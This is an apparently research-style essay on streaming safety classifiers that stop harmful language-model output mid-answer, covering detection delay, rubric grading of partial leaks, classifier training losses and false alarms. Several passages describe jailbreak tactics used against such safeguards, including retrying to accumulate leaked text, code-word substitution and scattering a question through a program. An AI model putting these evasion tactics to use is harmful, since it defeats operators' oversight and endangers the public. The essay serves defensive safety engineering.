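A safety claim for a streaming classifier should name the event the classifier is meant to prevent. Otherwise, a claim such as "the system stops dangerous answers in time" is ambiguous, because the system could stop an answer early enough to prevent the harmful act but too late to prevent disclosure.

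### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The comparison with a plant is sound in two respects. A streaming classifier has the same chain of sensor, logic solver and final element, so its delays add up in the same way. The event is also irreversible in both cases. A burst column can't be returned to its earlier state, and Cao and colleagues make the same point about streamed video, where viewers have already seen the harmful content if it is caught afterwards.

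Unlike a plant, the user of a language model may try to defeat the safety system, for example by asking for the harmful part first. Even without this trick, the harmful part tends to come early. It began in the first sentence in 91% of the answers Kavumba and colleagues used to test timing. The formula for exposure doesn't depend on where the harmful part begins, but an early start gives the classifier less context, which may lengthen the detection delay.

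Very short answers are even harder to stop in time. *HaloGuard 2.0* covers harmful answers that are only one to three tokens long. At 80 tokens a second, a three-token answer is complete in about 40 milliseconds, well before a 250-millisecond stop takes effect. A fixed hold-back helps only if the system also waits for the classifier's verdict before releasing the end of the answer. If it releases the held text as soon as the model finishes, the last 50 tokens of every answer effectively have no hold-back, so a three-token answer is not held back at all.

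This makes the condition harder to meet, but the condition still applies. Some plant hazards, such as the overspeeding compressor, also develop too fast for the usual equipment. The calculation is still useful in such cases because it shows that the safeguard is too slow and that the designers need something else. For very short harmful answers, they need to have the full answer checked before any of it is shown.

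Another difference is that people must judge how much harmful text is tolerable, whereas engineers can calculate how quickly a column heats up and test how much pressure its steel can take. Two experts may disagree widely about how many words of a poison recipe are too many. The right limit also changes if the user asks the model for terse notes, which fit more of the method into each token.

Plant engineers allow for uncertainty by using the equipment's design limit as the end point. An operator can likewise set the tolerable exposure low, or at zero for the most dangerous subjects. The operator can still apply the condition, but the result is only as reliable as the judgement used to set that figure, so an operator who reports a tolerable exposure of 20 tokens should not present it as a measurement.

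The analogy fails when the user can try again. After a shutdown, the pressure in a column returns to normal, and the next failure starts from there. When a classifier stops a stream, the user keeps the text that has already arrived and can send another request a few seconds later. Cao and colleagues tested repeated attempts on their video safeguard by sending the same request many times and keeping whichever video got through. Total exposure rose from 2.53 harmful frames to 8.28.

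With text, a user could ask after each interruption for the part that comes next. Suppose 10 harmful tokens get out per attempt and the tolerable exposure is 30. Each answer stays within the limit, but after 55 attempts the user could have 550 tokens, the length of an average harmful answer. A limit on each answer therefore can't show that the harm has been prevented, however accurately the operator measures the delays.

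The condition can be repaired by applying it to everything a user receives on the same subject:

exposure per attempt × number of attempts ≤ tolerable exposure

If the hold-back brings the exposure to zero on every attempt, the number of attempts doesn't matter. Otherwise the operator has to limit attempts. In this example, the system would have to suspend the user after the third and recognise the same person returning with a new account.

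## How much harm a partial answer does

A tolerable exposure of 20 tokens would be far too high for some kinds of harm and needlessly low for others. Researchers seldom state a tolerable exposure, but their rules for grading harmful answers imply one.

### Short harms and long ones

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) grades answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. An answer that essentially refuses but leaks a minor risky detail scores 2, and help that is too vague or incomplete to act on scores 3. An answer that fully complies scores 5, whether it gives full step-by-step instructions or only the one-word slur that the user asked for.

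A slur does harm when someone reads it, so the tolerable exposure is zero. The same is true of a message that urges a person in crisis to hurt themselves. One short sentence may be enough to cause the harm, and cutting off the paragraph that follows does not undo it.

Leaking two thirds of a password may do almost as much harm as leaking all of it. Suppose a password has 12 random characters, each with 95 possibilities. If the stream stops after eight of them, a thief has 95⁴, or about 81 million, combinations left to try. A computer can try that many quickly if nothing limits the number of guesses.

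For an agent, harm should be counted in completed commands, because a command does nothing until software runs it. The model can safely write out a whole harmful command if the system checks it before running it. The system must also discard any command that a stop has cut short, because an instruction to delete one subfolder could become an instruction to delete the entire folder if it is cut off just before the subfolder's name.

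A classifier can stop a long technical procedure later than other harmful text, because a missing part can make the rest useless. How much a partial procedure helps depends on what the user could find elsewhere. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher shared examples of harmful answers that supposedly came from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the model had written only some of them, and that those contained general information from public sources. A test that checked only for dangerous subject matter might have counted the same answers as a serious leak.

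Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reports that the company is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The framework would rate jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. The amount of text released is not one of the four criteria.

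*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) counts any attempt to comply with a harmful request as harmful, even if the answer is vague, wrong or of no practical use. This is a sensible test of whether a model's training to refuse has held up. Applied to a streaming classifier, though, it would set the tolerable exposure close to zero for every subject, and stopping the output ten words into a 50-page procedure could count as a failure.

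### Grading by rubric

The usual measure of partial disclosure for long procedures is a rubric, a list of the important points in a full answer. Sharma and colleagues used rubrics in a bug bounty, which offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To make a rubric, the researchers asked a version of the model that answers everything each question five times. Another language model picked out the key phrases in those answers and grouped them by topic, typically 8 to 18 topics per answer. The researchers then combined the five lists into one. A tested answer earns a point for each topic if it contains at least one of that topic's key phrases.

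Even an unrestricted answer rarely earns every point. Most cover about two thirds of the combined list, so the researchers compared each score with the average unrestricted score instead of the maximum. They used two pass marks, at which an answer counted as a successful jailbreak:

- In the bug bounty, the answer had to reach half the average unrestricted score.
- In automated tests, it had to reach a quarter of that score and cover at least two distinct harmful topics. A language model also had to confirm that it answered the original question.

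Both pass marks round up to a whole topic. If a rubric has 12 topics and unrestricted answers cover nine of them on average, the pass mark is five topics in the bounty and three in the automated tests.

With a pass mark of five topics, an answer covering four counts as safe, so the tolerable exposure is four topics. If an unrestricted answer of 540 tokens spreads its nine topics evenly, each takes 60 tokens, and the tolerable exposure is roughly 240 tokens.

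| | Bug bounty | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 5 topics | 3 topics |
| Most that still counts as safe | 4 topics | 2 topics |
| Approximate tolerable exposure | 240 tokens | 120 tokens |

The poison answer that stopped after 50 harmful tokens would count as safe under both rules, although it broke a 20-token limit. Sharma and colleagues also had a language model compare answers cut off at the alarm with unrestricted ones, so their measurement of how early the classifier acts depends on a similar judgement.

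The pass mark for counting a question as answered can change the result considerably. When an answer needed only half the score of an unrestricted one, nine of the participants' jailbreaks answered more than six of the ten questions. When it needed about as much detail as an unrestricted one, no jailbreak answered more than five. The safeguard looks better under the second rule because more harmful text can get out before a question counts as answered.

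*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's system and keeps the 50% mark. Attackers earn a bonus for answers that reach 75%, and a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers that reach the 50% mark on more than five of eight questions. These rules are reasonable for paying attackers and comparing safeguards, but neither paper shows that an answer just below 50% is harmless.

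### What a rubric can miss

Sharma and colleagues have doubts about their own rubrics. Some participants earned points by getting the model to write very long answers, which included more of the expected phrases. Others got general technical text that matched the rubric without explaining how to carry out the dangerous task. One submission covered five of 12 topics, enough to pass, but when the researchers read it, they judged it less useful than an unrestricted answer.

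Scoring that rewards longer answers is a particular problem when testing a streaming classifier. Stopping an answer shortens it, which tends to lower its score, so the classifier can get credit even when it has only cut padding.

A rubric can also make a leak look less serious than it is, because every topic is worth one point. Suppose a user already knows eight of the nine topics from textbooks. An answer that supplies only the ninth scores one point and counts as safe, but it completes the user's knowledge, so the tolerable exposure for this user is less than one topic.

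An operator could deal with this by giving crucial topics more weight, or by treating any disclosure of them as a failure. Someone would then have to decide which topics are crucial, and those might differ for a novice and a trained chemist.

### A process with many steps

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much partial answers help an attacker. The attacker must complete all N steps of a scientific process. Each step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker gets as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise.

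Going by the most successful participant in the bug bounty, the researchers assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The average chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

With an unrestricted model, the attacker's chance of completing each step is 0.95 rather than 0.77. This difference compounds, because the chance of completing all N steps is 0.95ᴺ rather than 0.77ᴺ.

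| Steps | Chance with unrestricted model | Chance with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.54% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

In this model, withholding half the detail gives strong protection against a 50-step process but very little against a one-step task, where the attacker still succeeds half the time. A 50% pass mark could therefore be more than strict enough for a long process but much too lenient for a short one.

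The paper reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for 50 steps, compared with 36,000-fold in the table. The paper's figure comes from random samples drawn from the model, which may explain the difference. The table's figure is a ratio of average chances of success, and a few lucky attackers who get full detail on unusually many steps raise the average. A typical attacker gets full detail on 30 steps and half on 20, and has a chance of 0.95³⁰ × 0.5²⁰, or about 0.0000002. That is a reduction of about 376,000-fold, and the published median lies between this and the table's figure.

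Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and list its simplifications. Changing these one at a time, while keeping the 50 steps and the same success rates, shows how much the result depends on each.

The model treats the steps as independent, so getting full detail on one doesn't change the chance of getting it on the next. But a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on others. In the extreme case, 60% of attackers get full detail on every step and 40% get half the detail on every step. The first group succeeds as often as it would without safeguards, so the safeguards reduce the overall chance of success by a factor of only about 1.7. This is why Anthropic's researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject.

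Treating every step as equally difficult is another simplification. In the bug bounty, only four of the submitted jailbreaks worked on the hardest question, while more than 30 worked on the easiest. If public textbooks explain 40 of the 50 steps as well as the model does, the safeguards affect only the other ten, and they reduce the overall chance of success about 8-fold. But if the safeguards block one essential step almost completely, cutting the chance of completing it from 95% to 5%, that alone would reduce the overall chance 19-fold.

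The most important assumption may be that nobody recovers from a mistake. Sharma and colleagues note that a real attacker could often ask further questions and try again. If the attacker can retry every failed step once, with a new chance of a detailed answer, the reduction falls from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold. With two retries, it falls to about 1.8-fold. Retrying isn't always possible, since a novice may not notice a mistake until much later or may run out of materials. Even so, a result that shrinks this much after two retries is weak evidence that partial answers are safe.

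Other assumptions favour the attacker. The 60% comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who also learned which of their answers had passed. Jailbreaks can also make answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another.

Even a complete answer doesn't give a novice practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which novices, some of them helped by leading language models, attempted laboratory tasks that required manual dexterity, sterile technique and procedures lasting several days. If a novice with perfect instructions had only an 80% chance of completing each step because of a lack of skill, the chance of completing 50 steps would be about 1 in 70,000, even without safeguards.

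Clymer and colleagues instead account for retries by counting the time they take. They grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model gives. They then estimate how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day. With an unrestricted model, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days in total, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce the risk to the extent that people give up before then.

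This method needs expert estimates of how long attackers persist, and Clymer and colleagues describe its parameters as highly uncertain. But it avoids the assumption that one failed step ends the project.

### Adding up attempts and accounts

Exposure adds up over repeated attempts. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, prove a version of this for information instead of tokens. They measure leakage by how much more confident a user becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one answer below ε, their limit on the leakage from k answers is

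k × ε + an allowance for connections between the answers

The allowance is zero if the answers are independent in a particular statistical sense. An operator who wants to keep total leakage below 1 unit over 100 answers can then limit each answer to 0.01 units.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that meets such a strict limit by randomly returning empty answers. If the worst answer could leak 1 unit and the limit is 0.01, the system can give a real answer only 1% of the time. Applying this to every question would make the model useless to honest users, so operators have a strong reason to track what each user has already received.

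Database designers faced the same problem earlier. A statistical database may withhold individual records but still answer questions about groups of people. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) summarises a result by Dinur and Nissim, who showed that someone who asks enough of these questions can reconstruct almost the whole database. To prevent this, the answers must contain errors that grow with the square root of the number of records. For 10,000 people, the errors would be on the order of 100, which would make many small counts useless.

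Reducing the exposure per answer still helps, because the attacker then needs more answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a lower limit for an attacker trying to discover a hidden property of a model:

minimum number of queries = log(1 / error rate) / information per answer

An attacker who accepts one error in a thousand needs about 10 bits of information. That takes at least 10 queries if each answer leaks one bit, and at least 100 if each leaks a tenth of a bit. This calculation does not apply directly to dangerous instructions, because their usefulness is hard to express in bits. The relationship is similar, though, so a safeguard that leaks a tenth as much per attempt gives the operator about ten times as many attempts in which to notice the pattern.

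A streaming classifier that examines one answer at a time cannot detect misuse spread across many requests, particularly if each answer looks harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. A request for help with a cover letter is ordinary, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone looks at many requests together. The paper recommends safeguards that keep a record of each user's past requests and answers, and block the user when together they suggest misuse.

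This record has to cover all of a user's conversations, because the user can remember what they learned in earlier ones, and all of the user's accounts that the operator can link. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, but they acknowledge that attackers may switch between several.

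## How a classifier scores an unfinished answer

The sooner a streaming classifier flags a harmful answer, the less harmful text gets out in each answer and the more answers an attacker needs. How soon it can do this depends largely on how it was trained. Developers usually train it on complete answers, each labeled as a whole as harmful or harmless. In use, the classifier has to score an answer after each new token, but the training data has no labels for these partial answers.

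### The training problem

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct labels. Most streaming classifiers use a loss called binary cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the loss is

−ln(p) for a harmful example, and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 on a harmful example and 2.30 on a harmless one, so confident mistakes are expensive.

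The simplest way to train on fragments is to give each one the label of the complete answer. This is a problem when harmful and harmless answers begin the same way. Suppose 100 answers in the training data begin "The safest way to mix bleach and ammonia is", and half of them go on to give instructions for the gas. A score of 0.5 gives the lowest average loss on this opening, although the words themselves are harmless. In general, the score that minimizes average loss is the fraction of training answers with the same opening that are harmful.

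Harmful answers contain a lot of harmless text. In the data that Li and colleagues collected, only 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts were themselves harmful.

Running a classifier built for finished answers on fragments doesn't solve the problem, because it flags many harmless answers. Li and colleagues, who criticised this practice, tested it with a seven-billion-parameter classifier. The classifier correctly passed 93% of harmless answers when it scored each one only at the end. When it scored every growing fragment, it still caught 98% of the harmful answers but passed only 63% of the harmless ones.

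A streaming classifier can raise a false alarm at any token, and a single alarm ends the answer. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the classifier would stop about 5% of harmless 550-token answers. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but the classifier still has to be far more reliable on each token than one that makes a single decision per answer.

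### One label for every token

Sharma and colleagues built their 2025 output classifier from a language model. For each token, a language model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The researchers added a value head, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a single number z, the logit. A standard formula converts this to a probability:

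p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, −4 gives about 0.02 and +4 gives about 0.98. The system stores its calculations for earlier tokens, so it can score a new token without processing the whole answer again.

The researchers trained this classifier to predict the label of the full answer at every token. The loss for one answer is

λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all tokens of the cross-entropy between the answer's label and p

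The next-token loss measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, the underlying language model's original training task. Including this loss in the total stabilises training, and λ sets its weight.

This sum treats each token's score separately, but in use the scores are not separate. Once a score passes the threshold, the stream stops, and a low score on the next token can't bring the answer back. The researchers therefore also used the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. The difference shows up in a harmless answer of four tokens with one brief false alarm:

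| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Running maximum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.72 |

With the running maximum, the false alarm at token 2 adds to the loss at every later token. In an answer of 500 tokens it counts 499 times, so training strongly discourages early false alarms. In a harmful answer, a high score counts as correct for the rest of the text, so the classifier doesn't have to keep its later scores high.

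However, training with the running maximum can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. At the beginning of training, when the scores mean little, that token may be highest by chance. Sharma and colleagues solved this by shifting gradually from one score to the other:

p = (1 − ω) × direct score + ω × running maximum

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three quarters complete.

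This method improved the classifier's performance, but the harmless opening of a harmful answer is still labeled "harmful". Training therefore raises the opening's score, and only harmless answers with similar openings lower it again.

### Probes on the model's own activations

Cunningham and colleagues changed the source of the activations and the loss in the 2026 version. Their linear probe works like the value head but uses the activations of the model writing the answer, so no second model has to process the text. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, they calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

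The probe uses every layer, and it was less accurate in tests with fewer. The researchers also smoothed its output by averaging the logits of the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 of those tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +6. The high logit alone means a probability above 99%, but the average is −3.4, which means about 3%. Smoothing therefore prevents false alarms from a single odd token, but it also slows the response when harm begins. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gradually discounts older tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

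The new loss deals with the shared openings. Instead of counting every token equally, it gives each one a weight:

weight of token t = e^(z_t / τ) / (sum of e^(z / τ) over all scored tokens)

Here z_t is the smoothed logit at token t, and the constant τ (1 in the experiments) controls how strongly the loss favours high scores.

A harmful answer of 100 tokens might begin with 50 tokens of harmless introduction, with logits of −4, followed by 50 harmful tokens with logits of +4. Each harmful token then has e⁸ (about 2,981) times the weight of an introductory token. The 50 introductory tokens together make up about 0.03% of the total weight, so the label "harmful" hardly affects them.

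A harmless answer might begin with the same 50 tokens and have logits of −4 throughout. All its tokens have equal weight, so the introduction accounts for half of the total weight. The probe therefore learns how to score the introduction almost entirely from the harmless answer, and can keep the introduction's score low. With equal weights in both answers, training would have pushed that score towards 0.5.

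The weighting also penalises false alarms. If one token in the harmless answer had a smoothed logit of +4, it would receive about 97% of the weight, so training would focus on correcting it.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the losses on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from the model. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Weighting and smoothing together stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than the running maximum or the gradual shift from 2025. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came anywhere in the answer. The results therefore show that the new loss better separates harmful answers from harmless ones, but they don't show whether it raises the alarm earlier.

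### Reading the answer with its prompt

The 2025 output classifier examined the answer without the user's prompt. Some attackers exploited this by telling the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavourings", so the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the instruction. A separate input classifier was supposed to catch such instructions, but attackers could hide them, for example by scattering pieces of a question through a long computer program.

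Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes. This also helps against questions that are split into scattered pieces, because the model often has to put the pieces back together in its answer.

In tests, attackers found one serious jailbreak for about every 53,000 queries against the older design and one for every 113,000 against the exchange classifier. This comparison is not conclusive, because attackers found only two serious jailbreaks against the exchange classifier, and one more would have changed the rate considerably. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, which may explain some of the improvement, and it made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

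### Labelling the harmful words

Researchers can also label the harmful parts of each answer. For their Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues first tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They also compared how likely each word was in a model with safety training and in one without, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

The researchers settled on a simpler procedure, in which a language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. They discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole answer. In harmful sentences, they then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" as harmless. This produced about 29,000 labelled prompts and answers.

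These labels are rough. In "mix the powder with water", the procedure would mark "water" as harmful even though the danger comes from the whole sentence. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a security team at Ant Group, says that a manual inspection found substantial noise in the labels.

The monitor has two scorers during training. One scores each token, and the other scores the complete answer from its last token. Both depend on the same underlying model, so what the model learns about complete answers can improve the scores of early tokens. The total loss is

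α × (token loss) + (1 − α) × (whole-answer loss) + β × (logic loss)

The constants α and β balance the three parts. The logic loss enforces the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If H is the whole-answer score and M is the highest token score, it equals

−ln(1 − H + H × M)

Suppose H is 0.9 and M is only 0.2, so the scorers disagree. The expression in brackets is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. Raising M to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. The formula does not penalize the opposite disagreement, where H is low and M is high, because if H is 0, the loss is 0 whatever the token scores are. The token loss therefore has to correct false alarms on tokens in harmless answers.

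With the logic loss, the largest monitor caught 97% of harmful answers, up from 92% without it, but it also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, up from 0.7%. The logic loss helped more than it hurt on this test set, where nearly half the answers were harmful. The extra false alarms would matter much more on ordinary traffic.

After training, the developers remove the whole-answer scorer. The monitor stops an answer once it has labeled k tokens harmful, where k is a number the operator chooses. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The k tokens don't have to be close together, so a few isolated mistakes in a very long harmless answer can add up to an alarm.

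### Labels from repeated continuations

To produce labels for a classifier called Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba's Qwen team looked for the point where an answer becomes harmful (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). For every token of a harmful answer, several language models received the text up to that point and continued it. A classifier for finished answers then checked the results. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the text up to that token became a candidate for the label "unsafe". The team chose 85% because this threshold agreed well with human judgements.

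This test alone marks too much text as unsafe, because the models may write something harmful even after a harmless opening. The team therefore told another language model to judge each candidate only by the words already there. The unsafe part starts at the first token that meets both conditions, and every later token is also labeled unsafe.

In an invented answer about car theft, the procedure might work like this:

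| Latest sentence in the answer | Harmful continuations | Judge's verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thieves prefer older cars." | 30% | Not needed | Safe |
| "Here is how to steal one." | 95% | Safe so far | Safe |
| "Smash the rear window." | 97% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The procedure takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per token, a 550-token answer would need 5,500 continuations, and the classifier would have to check every one.

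During training, a scoring layer on top of a language model predicts the label of each token, and the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens. In use, the system raises an alarm only if two tokens in a row score as unsafe or controversial.

### Later designs

Developers can also build an expected pattern of scores into the training loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, note that training only on the last token encourages a classifier to flag harm late, since it has to be right only at the end. Their loss labels the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, the loss favours scores that change rarely and do not fall. This suits answers that begin with a harmless introduction, but a slur in the first ten tokens gets the wrong label.

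Kelp also keeps a running memory of the evidence, starting from a summary of the prompt. At each token, it extends the latest change in that memory to anticipate rising risk. In use, the extension is only 1/2048 of the change, so it can hardly make the alarm sound earlier.

Three designs from 2026 each change a different part of the process. SingProbe still gives high-scoring tokens more weight, but only once the scores have spread out. Until then it weights all tokens equally, because a high score early in training may be pure noise (*SingProbe Technical Report*). *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does without streaming training. It takes a classifier for finished answers and uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find about 32 features that are stronger in harmful text. A weighted sum of those features gives the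 score for each token. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier that, after an alarm, predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and decides whether to confirm the alarm.

The Ant Group team compared four of the losses using the same model, data and probe design. In its results, 1 means the classifier always scores harmful items higher than harmless ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

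| Loss | Separating whole answers | Separating tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Kelp was best at recognising harmful answers but worst at finding the harmful part, perhaps because its loss barely constrains where the score should rise between the first and last ten tokens. It would be a reasonable choice for a system that only accepts or rejects finished answers, but a streaming classifier also needs good token scores. Weighting clearly improved token scores, but SingProbe's refinement made almost no difference to the average, and the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss did slightly better on the largest of the team's own test sets.

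### Detecting harm and predicting it

A high score can mean that the text already contains something harmful, or that something harmful is likely to follow. Only a classifier that predicts harm can raise an alarm before the harmful text begins, in which case its detection delay is negative.

In the earlier poison example, the harmful part begins at token 120 and the stopping delay is 20 tokens. An alarm at token 105 gives a detection delay of −15 tokens, so without hold-back the exposure is −15 + 20 = 5 tokens. An alarm at token 100 or earlier reduces the exposure to zero.

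Whether a classifier learns to predict depends largely on how its training treats the harmless opening of a harmful answer:

| Classifier | Harmless opening of a harmful answer | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Counts as harmful | Prediction |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ probe, SingProbe | Counts as harmful but has little weight | Detection |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Counts as harmless | Detection, with some prediction from the whole-answer scorer |
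| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Counts as harmless | Detection |
| Kelp | First ten tokens count as harmless | Mixed |

If the Qwen team had left out the judge, it would have trained a predictor. "Here is how to steal one" would have been labelled "unsafe", because 95% of its continuations were harmful. With the judge, the "unsafe" label starts only at the instruction to smash the window.

A classifier that predicts whether an unfinished answer will become harmful needs evidence about text the model has not written yet. The prompt is one source of that evidence, because an opening such as "Sure, here is the recipe" is a warning sign only after a dangerous request.

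The framing of an answer can also warn of harmful text. Li and colleagues describe an answer that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues, "However, for those who are determined", and offers a step-by-step guide. Their monitor responded to "However", which comes before the guide. The same word appears in many harmless answers, so it is useful only together with the surrounding text.

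The writing model's activations are a third source. The model uses them to choose the next token, so they must contain some information about that token before it appears. It is less clear how much information they contain about the next 20 or 50 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier made different mistakes more often than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks. So the activations add useful information, but it could be about the text already written.

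An early alarm on a harmful answer doesn't prove that the classifier predicted the harm, because a classifier that stopped every answer at the first token would also be early on all the harmful ones. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often raised their alarms before that token, which the researchers attribute to oversensitivity to individual keywords.

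To tell the difference, a test needs harmless answers with the same openings. The Ant Group team's test, SingStreamBench, includes harmful answers with harmless introductions, harmless answers with the same introductions, and polite refusals of dangerous requests. A classifier that relies too heavily on the prompt will flag these refusals, even though the model has done what its developers wanted.

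### The cost in false alarms

Predicting harm from little evidence produces many false alarms because harmful answers are rare. Suppose a certain opening is nine times as common in harmful answers as in harmless ones. If half the training answers are harmful, the correct score for this opening is 0.9. But in ordinary traffic, perhaps one answer in a thousand is harmful. The odds that an answer with this opening is harmful are then 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%, so if an operator stopped every answer at this point, more than 99% of the stopped answers would be harmless.

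Waiting for more text makes the classifier more accurate. If the next sentence is a thousand times as common in harmful answers as in harmless ones with the same opening, the probability that the answer is harmful rises to about 90%. But by then the user may already have received the harmful sentence.

The false alarms mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that stops an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Their bug bounty prototype, which they had set to be very strict, refused about 44% of all traffic. They reduced this rate in the later system partly by adding many more examples of permitted subjects to the training rules. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged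 more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

Tests on everyday material can miss this problem. The Ant Group team's larger probe raised false alarms on only 0.01% of answers to questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The version that weighted every token equally had the same false-alarm rate, although it was clearly worse at locating harm.

Wang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream on four collections of legitimate requests that sound dangerous. A small version wrongly refused 28.4% of them on average, and a version with about 13 times as many parameters refused 11.4%. However, the larger version let through 24% of jailbreaks, compared with 17% for the smaller one.

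FreoStream refused only 7.2% of the legitimate requests with the small version as its base. Without the verifier, it refused 28.7%, so almost all of the improvement came from checking the alarms. The verifier cancelled few correct alarms, since the share of successful jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5% with the verifier.

FreoStream uses prediction to cancel alarms, which makes the alarms more accurate but can't make them earlier. The verifier may generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before reaching a decision, and the main model continues its answer during that time. Unless the system holds that text back, the user receives it before the verifier finishes.

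## Why detection lags behind the first harmful words

Even a good streaming classifier usually flags an answer some tokens after the harmful part begins. A single token is rarely strong evidence of harm, and a classifier that acted on weak evidence would stop many harmless answers. Statisticians have studied this tradeoff between speed and false alarms since the 1950s, and their results give a rough lower limit on the delay.

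### Many chances to be wrong

A streaming classifier can raise a false alarm at any token, so its false-alarm rate per token must be far lower than the rate allowed per answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) notes that if answers are about 120 tokens long and at most 1% of them may be wrongly stopped, the classifier can raise a false alarm on only about one token in 12,000.

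Commercial services need far fewer false alarms than that. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops that share of harmless answers, which average 600 tokens. The average distance between false alarms is then

600 / 0.0005 = 1,200,000 tokens

That is about 900,000 words, or roughly ten novels.

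One way to reach this figure is to set a very high threshold for each token, but the classifier would then miss harmful answers in which every token looks only mildly suspicious. The other way is to wait until several tokens together suggest harm, which catches more of these answers but releases more of the text before the classifier acts.

### Quickest change detection

The field that studies this problem is called quickest change detection. A monitor receives a series of observations, and at some unknown moment the process generating them changes. The monitor should raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change, and rarely before it.

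The problem of detecting a change quickly comes from factory quality control, where an inspector wants to notice quickly that a machine has started making bad parts. In a streamed answer, the observations are the tokens and the change is the start of the harmful text. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, explains that the wish to react quickly often makes a monitor "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays.

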